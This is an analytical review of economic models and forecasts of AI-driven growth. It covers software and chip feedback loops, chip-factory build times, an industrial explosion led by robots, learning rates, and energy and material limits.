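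Golub's only real disagreement was with treating digital workers as labor that an economy accumulates. Golub held that the economy instead accumulates algorithms and specialized equipment, and that users switch digital workers on and off as needed. Golub also saw the model's fixed rule for how far human and AI work complement each other as a significant limitation, but left it for follow-up work. Golub argued that AI that now handles routine tasks for experienced staff might later supervise or replace them, and that letting the rule change could overturn some of the model's conclusions.

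Potlogea and Ho replied that people should be less confident in either extreme, given the criticism from both sides and how well the prediction of rapid growth held up under their cautious settings. This is a reasonable argument for uncertainty, but errors in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel out. They also concede that they can't identify the main reason the planner invests so much more than real investors do. Until someone identifies it, the gap is at least as likely to come from a fault in the model as from a mistake by investors.

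Later publications have not settled the matter. In its 2025 impact report, Epoch AI called GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation it knew of, and listed calibration against real-world data as further work. About a year after GATE's release, one of its researchers wrote for Epoch AI that the model had more than forty parameters and a "clunky" solution method.

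## Models that separate chip design from chip production

GATE makes it equally hard to expand chip production however capable AI becomes, so robots that build chip factories can't change its results. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, treat the building of chip factories as a feedback loop in its own right. Their essay, published by the research organization Forethought, describes three loops:

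- In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods behind AI.
- In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, so that each factory turns out better chips.
- In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, so that there are more chips.

The line between the last two isn't sharp. Better manufacturing processes can also let an existing factory make more chips, and Davidson and colleagues count that as chip technology.

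| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10^5-fold with energy captured on Earth |

They put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops. These figures leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

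They expect AI to take over the loops in the order the table lists them. Chip researchers pass much of their knowledge directly from master to apprentice, which leaves little data for training AI, and they have to run experiments in the physical world. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots.

New chip designs can go into production within weeks, but a few new chips add little to the world's total computing power. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months. If output followed revenue, factories would need about a year to make as many chips as they had made until then. A developer could avoid part of this delay by using a larger share of the new chips for its biggest training run.

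### The return to chip research

For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues start from Davidson's 2023 estimate of a return of about 5. That estimate covers all research inputs, including laboratories and equipment, but AI would directly multiply only the thinking. They assume thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, so they reduce the return from 5 to 3.

They then double the return to 6 because halving the cost of computing lets the same budget run twice as many AI researchers and also pay for larger training runs, which make each researcher more capable. Davidson had estimated that each doubling in the size of a training run doubles the work an AI system gets out of each operation one to two times, and they use the lower figure. They cut the return to about 4 because discoveries get harder to find, and allow for a further reduction because some experts think current chipmaking is near its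 limits.

Only the starting figure of 5 comes from the history of chips, and the rest are judgments. The 60% share of inputs assigned to thinking matters most, because the return is proportional to it. If the share were 20%, the returns of 3 and 6 would fall to 1 and 2, and a return of 1 is exactly the threshold for acceleration. The central return of 4 is well above that threshold, yet Davidson and colleagues give chip technology only a 65% chance of accelerating by itself. They describe the work as a rough research note, and that modest probability is easier to defend than the return of 4.

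Delays would also slow progress long before it reached the infinite rate the equation implies. At a return of 4, each doubling of what the AI researchers can do takes 59% as long as the one before. If the first took two years, the fourth would take five months, less time than factories would need to make a large stock of new chips.

For chip production, they rely on the argument that twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, rather than estimating a return from data. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that, for the economy as a whole, automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research might not.

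### Distance to physical limits

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) measures the room for growth in terms of energy. Total computing power is the energy that chips use multiplied by the operations they perform per joule. Better chip technology raises the operations per joule, and producing more chips raises the energy used.

Chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13 operations per joule. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the current type of chip could improve about 200-fold. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing must use to erase a bit of information, sets a higher ceiling. One joule can erase at most 3 × 10^20 bits. If an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, the ceiling is 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, or 3 million times the 2025 level. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could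 in principle exceed this ceiling.

For chip production, Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could rise 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could expand the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow about 300,000 times as much energy for chips.

| Source of growth | Room for growth | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips of the current type | 200-fold | 8 |
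| Better chips, up to Landauer's limit | 3 million-fold | 22 |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 300,000-fold | 18 |
| More chips, with all the sun's energy | 300 trillion-fold | 48 |

Most of the possible improvement in chips therefore depends on a way of computing for which nobody yet manufactures chips. Copying existing factories could produce more chips of the current type if there were enough materials and energy.

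The limits apply to FLOP per joule, but the return to chip research is measured in FLOP per dollar. FLOP per dollar can rise because chips use less energy or because they cost less to make, and only using less energy brings them closer to Landauer's limit. Cheaper manufacturing wouldn't raise the energy ceiling, but it would let the world reach that ceiling sooner.

### How two weak loops can accelerate together

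Suppose that software and chips each have a return to research of 0.6, so neither loop can accelerate by itself. Suppose also that AI does all the research in both fields, the number of chips stays the same, and new designs come into use immediately.

When cumulative research in either field doubles, that field's technology improves by a factor of 2^0.6, or 1.52. The next doubling requires twice as much research. If only software is improving, the AI researchers work 1.52 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 2/1.52, or 1.32, times as long as the last. If chips are also improving at the same pace, the researchers work 1.52 × 1.52, or 2.30, times as fast, and the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last.

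| | Software loop alone | Both loops |
|---|---|---|
| Combined return to research | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Length of each doubling of research relative to the last | 1.32 | 0.87 |
| Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year | 47 years | 5.8 years |
| Gain in effective compute by then | 64-fold | 4,096-fold |

With r_S for the return to software research and r_H for the return to chip research, progress accelerates if:

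r_S + r_H > 1

Davidson and colleagues use this rule to combine the loops, but warn that the returns are probably correlated. If more computing power doesn't make AI more capable, both chip loops are weaker than they look, and if greater intelligence doesn't speed up research, all three loops are. This correlation makes both very fast acceleration and no acceleration more likely than if the returns were independent.

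Adding the returns is valid only if each field helps the other. Suppose AI did no chip research and chips kept improving at a steady rate set by human researchers. With a software return of 0.6, software would settle into exponential growth at 1.5 times the growth rate of chip performance. Better chips would speed up software progress, but its growth rate would not keep rising.

### Research across many sectors

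The rule for adding returns comes from a project by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. The project's April 2025 slides, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), discuss the claim that AI systems able to automate AI research would quickly solve any remaining obstacles to automation. In 2026 the project became a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

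In the 2026 version, Davidson and colleagues treat the sectors as an innovation network, and the two-loop example is a small case of one. Their condition for explosive growth adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

The economic loop can make up for a shortfall in the technological one. Suppose software and chips each have a return of 0.4. The sum is 0.8, so progress slows down if research budgets are fixed. But if budgets rise by 19% every time AI researchers become twice as efficient, progress is exponential, and if budgets rise by more than that, progress is faster than exponential.

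The simulation by Davidson and colleagues reaches a singularity with only 5% automation outside software. A simplified Cobb-Douglas calculation shows how such a small share could matter. If AI does 5% of the work in chip research, the return to that research is weighted by 5%. A hardware return of 5.2 then contributes 0.26, so a software return of 0.74 brings the sum to the threshold of 1. The table gives the software return needed for other values, with research budgets fixed.

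| Return to hardware research | AI does 5% of chip research | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 5.2 | 0.74 | 0.48 | Any |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.30 | Any |

Hardware returns from 3 to 7 cover most of the historical estimates. Across that range, at a 5% share, the software return needed varies by only 0.2, far less than the uncertainty about software itself, which runs from 0.4 to 3.6. The share of chip research that AI can do has a larger effect. If the software return is 1.2, the central estimate, progress accelerates without any help from hardware, and the hardware return affects only the speed. (Counting the more capable AI that cheaper chips make possible would double the contribution from hardware.)

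The Cobb-Douglas function favors a large effect from AI because it assumes that ever more AI work can make up for a fixed amount of human work. If chip research needs the two in more fixed proportions, automating 5% of it soon stops helping, because the other 95% limits progress. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite such bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The forecast then depends on how quickly automation spreads through chip research, about which past returns to that research provide no evidence.

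### The cost and build time of chip factories

More chips require more factories, and analysts differ on whether those factories will become cheaper or quicker to build.

| Analysis | Cost of expanding production | Build time |
|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Rises with the speed of expansion, with no learning | A fixed adjustment timescale of two years |
| *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* | No cost equation, but robots improve through research | Years at first, then shorter as AI improves |

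Neither applies Wright's law to the factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) comes closer. It notes that mass-produced technologies tend to follow the law and suggests that general-purpose robots could too. It also expects industrial growth to massively increase chip production. But it applies the law to robots, and a chip factory is a huge construction project rather than a mass-produced good. Most of a factory's cost comes from the hundreds or thousands of specialized machines inside, so any learning rate for factories would mainly reflect how those machines get cheaper.

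Build times are easier to document. SemiWiki quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, saying that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, with "no shortcuts". Wei was answering a question about TeraFab, Elon Musk's plan to build chip factories for his own companies (also reported by Focus Taiwan). TSMC has an interest in discouraging new competitors, but other figures are similar. McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity* reports that factories in East Asia reach volume production 28 to 32 months after construction starts, compared with 40 to 50 months in Europe and more than 50 for some in the United States.

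McKinsey attributes the longer times to permits and construction delays, and adds that more projects now have to rely on crews with little experience building chip factories. Some of the delay therefore comes from rules and inexperience, which could change. The East Asian figure is closer to what current methods allow.

A long build time weakens the effect of falling costs. Suppose that the number of factories under construction is always proportional to the capacity already in use, and that capacity would double every year if new factories opened at once. With a delay of L years, the growth rate g satisfies

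g = a × e^(−gL)

where a is the growth rate without a delay. The table compares this case with one in which factories cost a quarter as much, so that the same effort builds four times as many.

| Delay before a factory produces chips | Doubling time at the original cost | Doubling time at a quarter of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 3 months |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 8 months |
| 3 years | 2.4 years | 1.3 years |
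| 5 years | 3.1 years | 1.8 years |

Without a build delay, a fourfold fall in the cost of chip factories shortens the doubling time by three-quarters. With a delay of three to five years, the range Wei's figures imply, it shortens the doubling time by less than half. A model that applies Wright's law to chip factories but leaves out the build time would therefore greatly overstate how much learning speeds up growth. At a learning rate of 20%, a fourfold fall in cost would also take about six doublings of cumulative production.

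### Can AI shorten the delays?

*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory, considers AI that could do all digital office work at ten times human speed. The engineer estimates that over the following two to three years, such AI would raise the growth of capacity for the most advanced chips from 14% a year to about 17 or 18%, even if capable humanoid robots were also available. The doubling time would fall from 5.3 years to a little over four.

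The argument rests on physical processes that thinking can't speed up. A silicon wafer can take months to pass through thousands of steps, and a change at one step may cause faults hundreds of steps later. Many faults appear only in volume production, so leading-edge factories have needed one to two years of trial runs to get enough working chips. The machines that print the finest features cost about $300 million each. They take four to five months to assemble, and concrete takes about a month to reach full strength.

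The engineer thinks robots would add little because advanced factories already run almost automatically apart from maintenance and repairs, and people can train for entry-level technician jobs in 8 to 10 weeks. The engineer admits that the estimate of 20 to 30% faster growth is a guess.

The estimate also covers only a short period. A factory started on the first day would barely be producing chips after three years, so even a very strong production loop would have had little effect by then. The estimate is therefore more informative about how the loop would start than about whether it would later accelerate.

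A new chip manufacturing process also has to go through trial runs before it can produce chips in volume. New designs for an existing process avoid much of this work. The chip technology loop could therefore start quickly with better designs and slow down once further progress required new processes. As an example, Ord says that designing a successor to the current method of printing the most advanced chips could take decades.

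Davidson and colleagues reply that the delays can shrink. AI would first speed up the steps with the shortest delays, and the resulting progress would help engineers find quicker ways to do the rest. The Samsung engineer lists developments that would justify a different view, including accurate simulation of chip yields, concrete that hardens in hours, and a new way to print chips that can scale up quickly. The engineer sees no plausible path to any of these, whereas Davidson and colleagues expect far more capable AI to find improvements of this kind.

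Davidson and colleagues also point out that fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brainpower, in days. This shows that physics allows matter that computes to copy itself quickly. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and the comparison gives no estimate of how fast a chip factory could be built.

Delays might also grow with scale. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that data centers drawing more than a gigawatt take one to three years to build. xAI's Colossus, at about 300 megawatts, took 122 days, though this was exceptionally fast. Builders can limit these delays by working on several buildings at once. Similarly, an economy with enough robots could build many ordinary chip factories in parallel instead of a few enormous ones.

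*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, concludes that a shortage of skilled people will probably keep the cumulative computing capacity from chip manufacturing below 10^36 operations by 2034, though it still considers a large expansion plausible. AI and robots could ease this shortage if they learned the necessary skills, but only if they arrived in time to build the factories.

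How much the delays matter depends on how far software can improve first. Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible. In the rapid one, software alone increases effective compute at least a million-fold within months, and the resulting AI cuts the delays in chip research and production before progress slows. In the bumpy one, software improves only about a thousand-fold before it slows, and the chip loops then drive progress at a more modest pace. In the gradual one, neither software nor chip technology is enough to speed up progress, which starts at roughly its 2020–2024 pace and accelerates only as robots build more factories, until effective compute doubles every few months or faster.

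## Forethought's analysis of an industrial explosion

If robots can build more chip factories, they can build more factories of other kinds too. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) apply this argument to the whole physical economy in *The Industrial Explosion*. They expect physical production to take off later than AI research, partly because training data for robots is expensive to collect. They also think robot technology improves more slowly than AI, and estimate that its efficiency doubles every one to four years, compared with a year or less for algorithms.

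Forethought divides an industrial explosion into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then runs factories in which robots do all the work, and finally controls machines that build things atom by atom. The second stage requires only that all the machines together can make all the machines, so no single robot has to copy itself. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and most of its numbers are order-of-magnitude estimates.

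### AI-directed human labor

In the first stage, AI could monitor workers through cameras and microphones, coach them, and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better individual work would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Together, these gains multiply output by 12, which they round to 10.

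The figure for individuals comes from studies in which a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. Only about one worker in 700 is that good in a normal distribution, so the estimate assumes a large effect from AI coaching. One reader of the forum version of *The industrial explosion* objected that steelworks and chemical plants already run day and night, so better workers could add little without more ore and equipment. The reader also pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, which makes it hard to double their number. Another reader thought the gain could be larger in poor countries, and the authors agreed that their numbers fit the United States best.

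A tenfold gain equals a little over three doublings of output, but it happens only once, so any further growth has to come from robots.

### The first doubling of the robots

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if robots did all the physical work, with today's machinery and as much AI as anyone could use.

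Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on a calculation from national accounts. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If the manufacturers had made only new factories and machines, they would have matched the value of their existing stock in 5.4/2.6, or 2.1, years. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to cut this by a factor of two to four, to between 6 and 12 months. They print the formula upside down and write billions instead of trillions, but neither error affects the result. The calculation leaves out wages, which are roughly half the cost of making capital goods, but Davidson and Hadshar think running factories around the clock would more than make up for that.

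The ratio also leaves out two effects. New factories can help build the next ones, which shortens the doubling time from 2.1 years to 1.4. But factories also wear out, and if a tenth of the stock needs replacing each year, the doubling time goes back up to 1.8 years.

The other method is to estimate how quickly a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000. Humanoids cost $30,000 to $150,000 to make, so Davidson and Hadshar use $100,000, which the robot would earn back in five months.

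They reject five months as too short, because the price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. If the maker spreads the cost of the factory over ten years but the robots have to double in one, the factories must double in one year too, and the charge rises tenfold. They don't say how much of the $100,000 is factory cost. If that share is f, the doubling time T in years satisfies the following equation, in thousands of dollars:

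240 × T = 100 × (1 − f) + 100 × f × (10/T)

| Factory's share of the robot's price | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5 months |
| 20% | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years |
| 100% | 2.0 years |

This matches the one to two years that Davidson and Hadshar reach by rougher reasoning. They then suggest halving the estimate, because perhaps half the cost of a robot now pays for human thinking that AI would do almost for free. This brings the second method's estimate to a year or less as well.

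Both methods assume that the robots' entire output goes into making more robots and factories. An author reply on the forum version of *The industrial explosion* notes that economies today reinvest only about 20% of output, and that doublings would take five times as long if this continued. Wear makes the slowdown larger. Suppose AI doubles the productivity of American factories, so that they produce 96% of their own value each year, and a tenth of the stock wears out annually. The doubling time is then 10 months if the economy reinvests everything, 1.8 years if it reinvests half, and 7.5 years if it reinvests a fifth.

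Davidson and Hadshar give inconsistent estimates of how long the first doubling would take. In the main text, they estimate around a year. Their appendix ends with "a few years", after noting that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. They use one year in the rest of their analysis.

### The learning rate

As in the production loop, the growth rate doubles when machines become twice as easy to make. Davidson and Hadshar therefore ask how many times production must double before costs halve. They say they have no trustworthy data on this for robots, so they collect figures from other industries. If costs halve after n doublings, the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−1/n), which gives the last column of this table.

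| Sector | Source | Doublings needed to halve cost | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Nagy and colleagues | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | Nagy and colleagues | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | Nagy and colleagues | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other, mostly electrical | Nagy and colleagues | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Whole economy | Bloom and colleagues | 3 | 21% |
| Agriculture | Bloom and colleagues | 2–10 | 7–29% |
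| Moore's law | Bloom and colleagues | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots | ARK Invest | 1 | 50% |

ARK Invest, an investment firm, doesn't publish the data behind its figure for robots. Davidson and Hadshar exclude Moore's law as an outlier and use a range of one to five doublings, or learning rates of 50% down to 13%. Their middle case is three doublings, or 21%. Three sectors in the table extend to ten doublings, so a learning rate of 7% would also have been defensible.

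The rows from Bloom and colleagues measure progress per doubling of cumulative research instead of units produced. A reader objected to the 97% for Moore's law because transistor costs are usually said to fall 20–30%, but that figure is per doubling of output. The same distinction applied in Davidson's takeoff model. To use research figures here, Davidson and Hadshar assume that the world's cumulative research on robots doubles each time the robot population does. That could hold once robots are numerous, but at the start the total would already include decades of human research, so doubling it would take many robots.

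Forethought doesn't publish a year-by-year path. The next table illustrates one by applying Forethought's rule to a first doubling that takes one year, with the 7% case added.

| Doublings needed to halve cost | Learning rate | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 weeks | 17 hours | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 21% | 5 months | 6.5 weeks | 4.4 years |
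| 5 | 13% | 7 months | 15 weeks | 5.8 years |
| 10 | 7% | 9 months | 28 weeks | 7.5 years |

The total time for ten doublings varies less than fourfold across the table, but the length of the tenth doubling varies almost 300-fold. Forecasts of when there will be a thousand times more robots are therefore much less uncertain than forecasts of how fast the number of robots will be growing by then.

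One reader argued that superintelligent AI should learn faster than people and so have a higher learning rate. The authors replied that if AI learned ten times as much from each robot it made, costs would drop once but the learning rate would stay the same. At their middle learning rate, ten times the experience cuts costs by 54%. In their example, the robots would reach a one-month doubling time at a population of 10 billion instead of 100 billion. The reader answered that better methods can sometimes replace thousands of failed attempts, as when modern engineers build a working rope bridge on the first try. The authors conceded that a permanently higher learning rate was plausible but still leaned toward a single large gain.

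### How short a doubling could get

To find the shortest possible doubling time, Davidson and Hadshar calculate how many robots the Earth could power. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the planet, and 5% of that could power 10^14 humanoids as efficient as the human body, which uses 100 watts. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids existed when they wrote, even counting social robots generously, so production could grow a billionfold, or about 30 doublings.

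Forethought concludes that by then the doubling time would have fallen from a year to a few days in the conservative case, a few hours in the middle case, and less than a second in the aggressive case. The number of existing humanoids matters little here, because starting from the lower total of around 21,000 implied by Denain and Rivière's estimates would add just over two doublings to the 30.

A much larger problem is that the starting doubling time of one year is for the whole industrial system, including factories and machine tools, while the prior experience of 100,000 units counts only humanoids. Industry as a whole can't grow a billionfold on Earth. Forethought estimates that solar power could expand the world's energy supply about 3,000-fold. The next table repeats the calculation with that limit, using today's industrial stock as the prior experience.

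| Doublings needed to halve cost | Final doubling time, counting humanoids | Final doubling time, counting all industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 3 hours |
| 3 | 9 hours | 25 days |
| 5 | 6 days | 11 weeks |
| 10 | 7 weeks | 5 months |

In the middle case, changing what counts as experience lengthens the final doubling from hours to weeks. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge part of the problem by warning that factories or infrastructure with a less favorable learning rate could slow the whole process.

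Besides the extrapolation, Forethought again cites fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, and adds rats, which are stronger and more intelligent but take about six weeks. It originally treated these figures as an upper bound on speed, but agreed that "upper bound" was wrong after a reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design. Engineered systems might double faster than flies, or more slowly if nothing that small can rebuild an economy. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought still makes a case for weekly doublings.

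The argument for the third stage, nanotechnology, is that small things are quicker to build. An engineer who commented on the third part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that most industrial processes run about five times faster if everything is a fifth of the size. With this and other improvements, the engineer's estimate of the doubling time for a machine shop that copies itself fell from about a year to five weeks.

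Another reader of Davidson and Hadshar doubted that biology is a useful guide. Making industrial equipment takes about 100 megajoules of energy per kilogram, and the equipment handles 1 to 10 watts per kilogram, which implies a copying time of four months to three years. Animals need only about 1 megajoule per kilogram to grow because their food already contains the compounds they need, so at the same power they would take 1 to 12 days. On this view, tiny machines could double quickly while they consumed plants and animals, but would slow down once they had to extract metals from rock.

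The authors pointed to duckweed, which makes its own food from sunlight and still doubles in days. The reader replied that duckweed gets its materials from air and water, and that these materials need little purification. Machines that need steel or silicon have no such source. Advanced technology might reduce the energy required, but the growth of flies and duckweed doesn't show by how much.

### Binder's industry-by-industry test

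Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) is the most detailed quantitative follow-up. It replaces the single ratio for manufacturing with the purchases and equipment of 398 sectors. Its first part calculates the fastest rate at which all the sectors could grow together. The figures below assume that every plant runs day and night, with realistic pauses for maintenance. Each of the last three rows adds a further complication to the central case.

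| Assumption | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI chips are free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Central costs, with a $30,000 robot | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Central costs, plus costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Plus construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Plus consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

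These results support Davidson and Hadshar's estimate that the first doubling would take about a year. They aren't fully independent of that estimate, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the approach based on physical capital.

The table also shows that faster learning in robots and AI chips alone would add little to growth. Even if both became free, growth would rise by only 8%. In the fastest-growing economy, making robots is 1.4% of output, compared with 20% for construction and 17% for machinery. Davidson and Hadshar's rule that halving costs doubles growth therefore holds only if buildings, machine tools and power stations halve in cost too. Higher costs would have a larger effect. Robots and computing at ten times the central cost would lengthen the doubling time from 11 to 18 months, which is more than Binder suggests in his later article.

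The third part of the series covers how much growth could speed up without new technology. An economy without human workers wouldn't need offices or personnel departments. It could also build cheap equipment that wears out quickly, since a machine designed to last 30 years would soon be a negligible part of a much larger stock. Binder estimates that such changes would shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. In Davidson and Hadshar's middle case, an equal reduction from learning takes three doublings.

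In the same part, Forethought reports that with free labor, the American economy of 1947 could have reproduced its capital more than twice as fast as the economy of 2017. Over those 70 years, manufacturers replaced expensive workers with machines, which lowered costs but raised the capital needed per unit of output. Part of the historical fall in costs therefore did nothing to help machines make more machines, which is a problem for models that use historical learning rates. A robot economy would have a strong incentive to save capital instead, and might be as good at that as manufacturers were at saving labor, but past learning rates don't measure how well it would do so.

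### Energy and raw materials

A reader of the forum version of *The industrial explosion* argued that solar power sets a hard limit on growth. A solar panel takes between one and four years to generate the energy used to make it, and a wind turbine in Brazil took about half a year. Factories running on solar power would also need storage for cloudy weather. With a payback time of one year, solar capacity could double every eight months if all the power went into making more panels and each panel started generating immediately. If half the power went to the rest of the industrial system, doubling would take 17 months.

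Other readers replied that physics doesn't require so much energy to make a panel, and that advanced AI might develop fusion power. The original critic largely accepted this but expected fragility to limit how thin panels could get. Davidson and Hadshar treat energy as the limit on how many robots the Earth can support, partly because producing much more energy than the planet receives from the sun would overheat it. They don't calculate how quickly the power supply could grow.

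Binder estimates that, at the costs projected for 2030, an economy powered entirely by solar panels and four-hour batteries would double every 18 months, and one powered by nuclear plants every 17 months, compared with 11 months for today's mix of fuels. When a reader objected that four hours of storage isn't nearly enough, Binder agreed. He returns to energy payback times in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

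Davidson and Hadshar again assume that innovation will make up for scarcity of raw materials, as it has in the past. When a reader questioned this, they answered that societies have spent only a minority of their output on obtaining raw materials over the past few hundred years, and that faster growth would also supply more labor and machines for mining. The reader replied that output has grown by only four or five factors of ten in 10,000 years. That record makes a shortage unlikely during the next tenfold increase in output, but it is much weaker evidence about the next thousandfold increase.

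Binder checks for shortages metal by metal. Copper is among the hardest cases, since a tenfold larger economy would have to mine ores with about 0.15% copper, compared with 0.5% today, and its mines would need 3.3 times as much capital per ton. Aluminum can replace copper in most electrical uses. He estimates that poorer ores would reduce the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.77. Oil is scarcer, because quadrupling the economy would use up most of what remains. His estimates for metals stop at tenfold growth, so they support the early doublings but don't cover the thousandfold expansion that the fastest doubling times depend on.

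### Construction time

Another critic cited typical times for opening a mine: more than a decade of exploration and study, 1.8 years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years of construction. Forethought replied that a three-year construction time doesn't limit the economy to one doubling every three years, because builders could prepare for three yearly doublings by starting eight times as many mines at once. It also suggested that robots could build faster by working day and night without permit delays. This reply works for construction but leaves out the search for new deposits. It also requires investors to pay for mines years before anyone needs the ore. The critic expected soaring interest rates to make that unaffordable, while Forethought expected AI to generate enough revenue to cover it.

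Binder notes that materials for a factory arrive throughout its construction, so they wait on average about half the construction time. An average wait of two years for buildings would lengthen the doubling time from 11 to 17 months.

Construction delays affect the later doublings more. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which is exceptionally fast, but the tenth doubling in Davidson and Hadshar's middle case takes 6.5 weeks, less than a third of that time. They don't include a construction delay in their extrapolation, so for the later doublings they implicitly assume that building times will fall as fast as costs.

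The existing economy also produces the wrong mix of goods for an industrial explosion. Davidson and Hadshar expect early growth to be faster because companies can turn existing factories over to making robots. The second part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* supports this for robots, which pass 20 million in about four years, but not for the economy as a whole. Machine and metal production can double within months, but power generation can't double in the first two years, even if the economy reinvests everything beyond today's level of consumption. With construction delays, the first doubling takes around four years and the next roughly half as long. Repurposing existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most, since people still use most of them and much of the rest is housing.

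The savings rate matters less for the first doubling than Forethought's fivefold penalty implies. Without construction delays, power generation takes 2.4 years to double at the highest savings rates and just under six years if the economy saves only 20%. Early on, a shortage of factories that make machinery limits growth more than a shortage of savings does.

### Regulation and demand

Davidson and Hadshar leave regulation out of their estimates. They say people may choose to stop at any stage, and that their three stages describe what would happen if people did not. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, lists regulation among the things that could prevent growth from rising tenfold.

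Binder replies that rules would have to hold everywhere. If one American state banned robot factories, they would move to another, and a country that allowed them would soon be far richer and better armed than one that banned them. This argument relies on incentives rather than a calculation, and it is weakest at the beginning, when a few countries control most of the advanced chips and machine tools. A reader commenting on Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder thought the analyses showed that an industrial explosion is possible but provided very little information about how likely it is.

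One skeptic objected that demand would limit an industrial explosion, because people buy everything the economy makes, directly or indirectly, and nobody needs a new car every other day. A reader commenting on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* answered that automated factories can keep expanding without consumers if their owners have other goals, such as winning an economic or military arms race or remaking the world to fit their ideology or religion. The skeptic accepted that this could happen but saw it as a special scenario, not a normal extension of today's economy.

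Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough demand to absorb the first three or four doublings. Davidson and Hadshar's doubling times of days or weeks come much later, and by then most of the output would have to go to new kinds of consumption, to military competition, or to further expansion for its own sake.

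## Forecasts of how fast robot production could grow

Some forecasters estimate how quickly companies could expand today's robot factories. These forecasts mostly leave out the feedback from robots building more robots, so they are best suited to the first few years of a scale-up.

### Todd's estimate

Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, supposes that humanoids become good enough to do many manual jobs. He starts from a cost of about $100,000 per robot and output of perhaps 10,000 a year, and assumes that cost falls 20% each time production doubles. He takes the 20% from solar energy, and notes estimates of 5 to 40% for other industries. A thousandfold rise in production, or ten doublings, would cut the cost to about $10,000, roughly what it costs to make a car.

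Todd counts doublings of yearly production instead of cumulative output, which makes little difference while output grows steadily.

Todd points out that a humanoid uses about a tenth as much material as a car, so it might eventually cost $1,000, or $2,000 if the parts for fine movement stay hard to make. If the cost keeps falling 20% with each doubling of annual production, the 16.6 doublings from 10,000 to a billion robots a year would bring it to a similar figure, about $2,500. The table also shows both ends of his range.

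| Cost fall per doubling | Cost at 10 million a year | Cost at 1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $60,000 | $43,000 |
| 20% | $11,000 | $2,500 |
| 40% | $600 | $21 |

An 80-kilogram robot can't cost $21, because the same weight of steel costs more than that, so a 40% rate would have to stop holding well before the price fell that low.

Todd calculates the number of robots in his forecast from the weight of cars produced each year, without using a learning rate. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each. If converted car plants turned out half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks reaching that rate might take less than five years. If companies couldn't use car plants and output only doubled every year, it would take 17 years. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the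 scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than any in the historical record.

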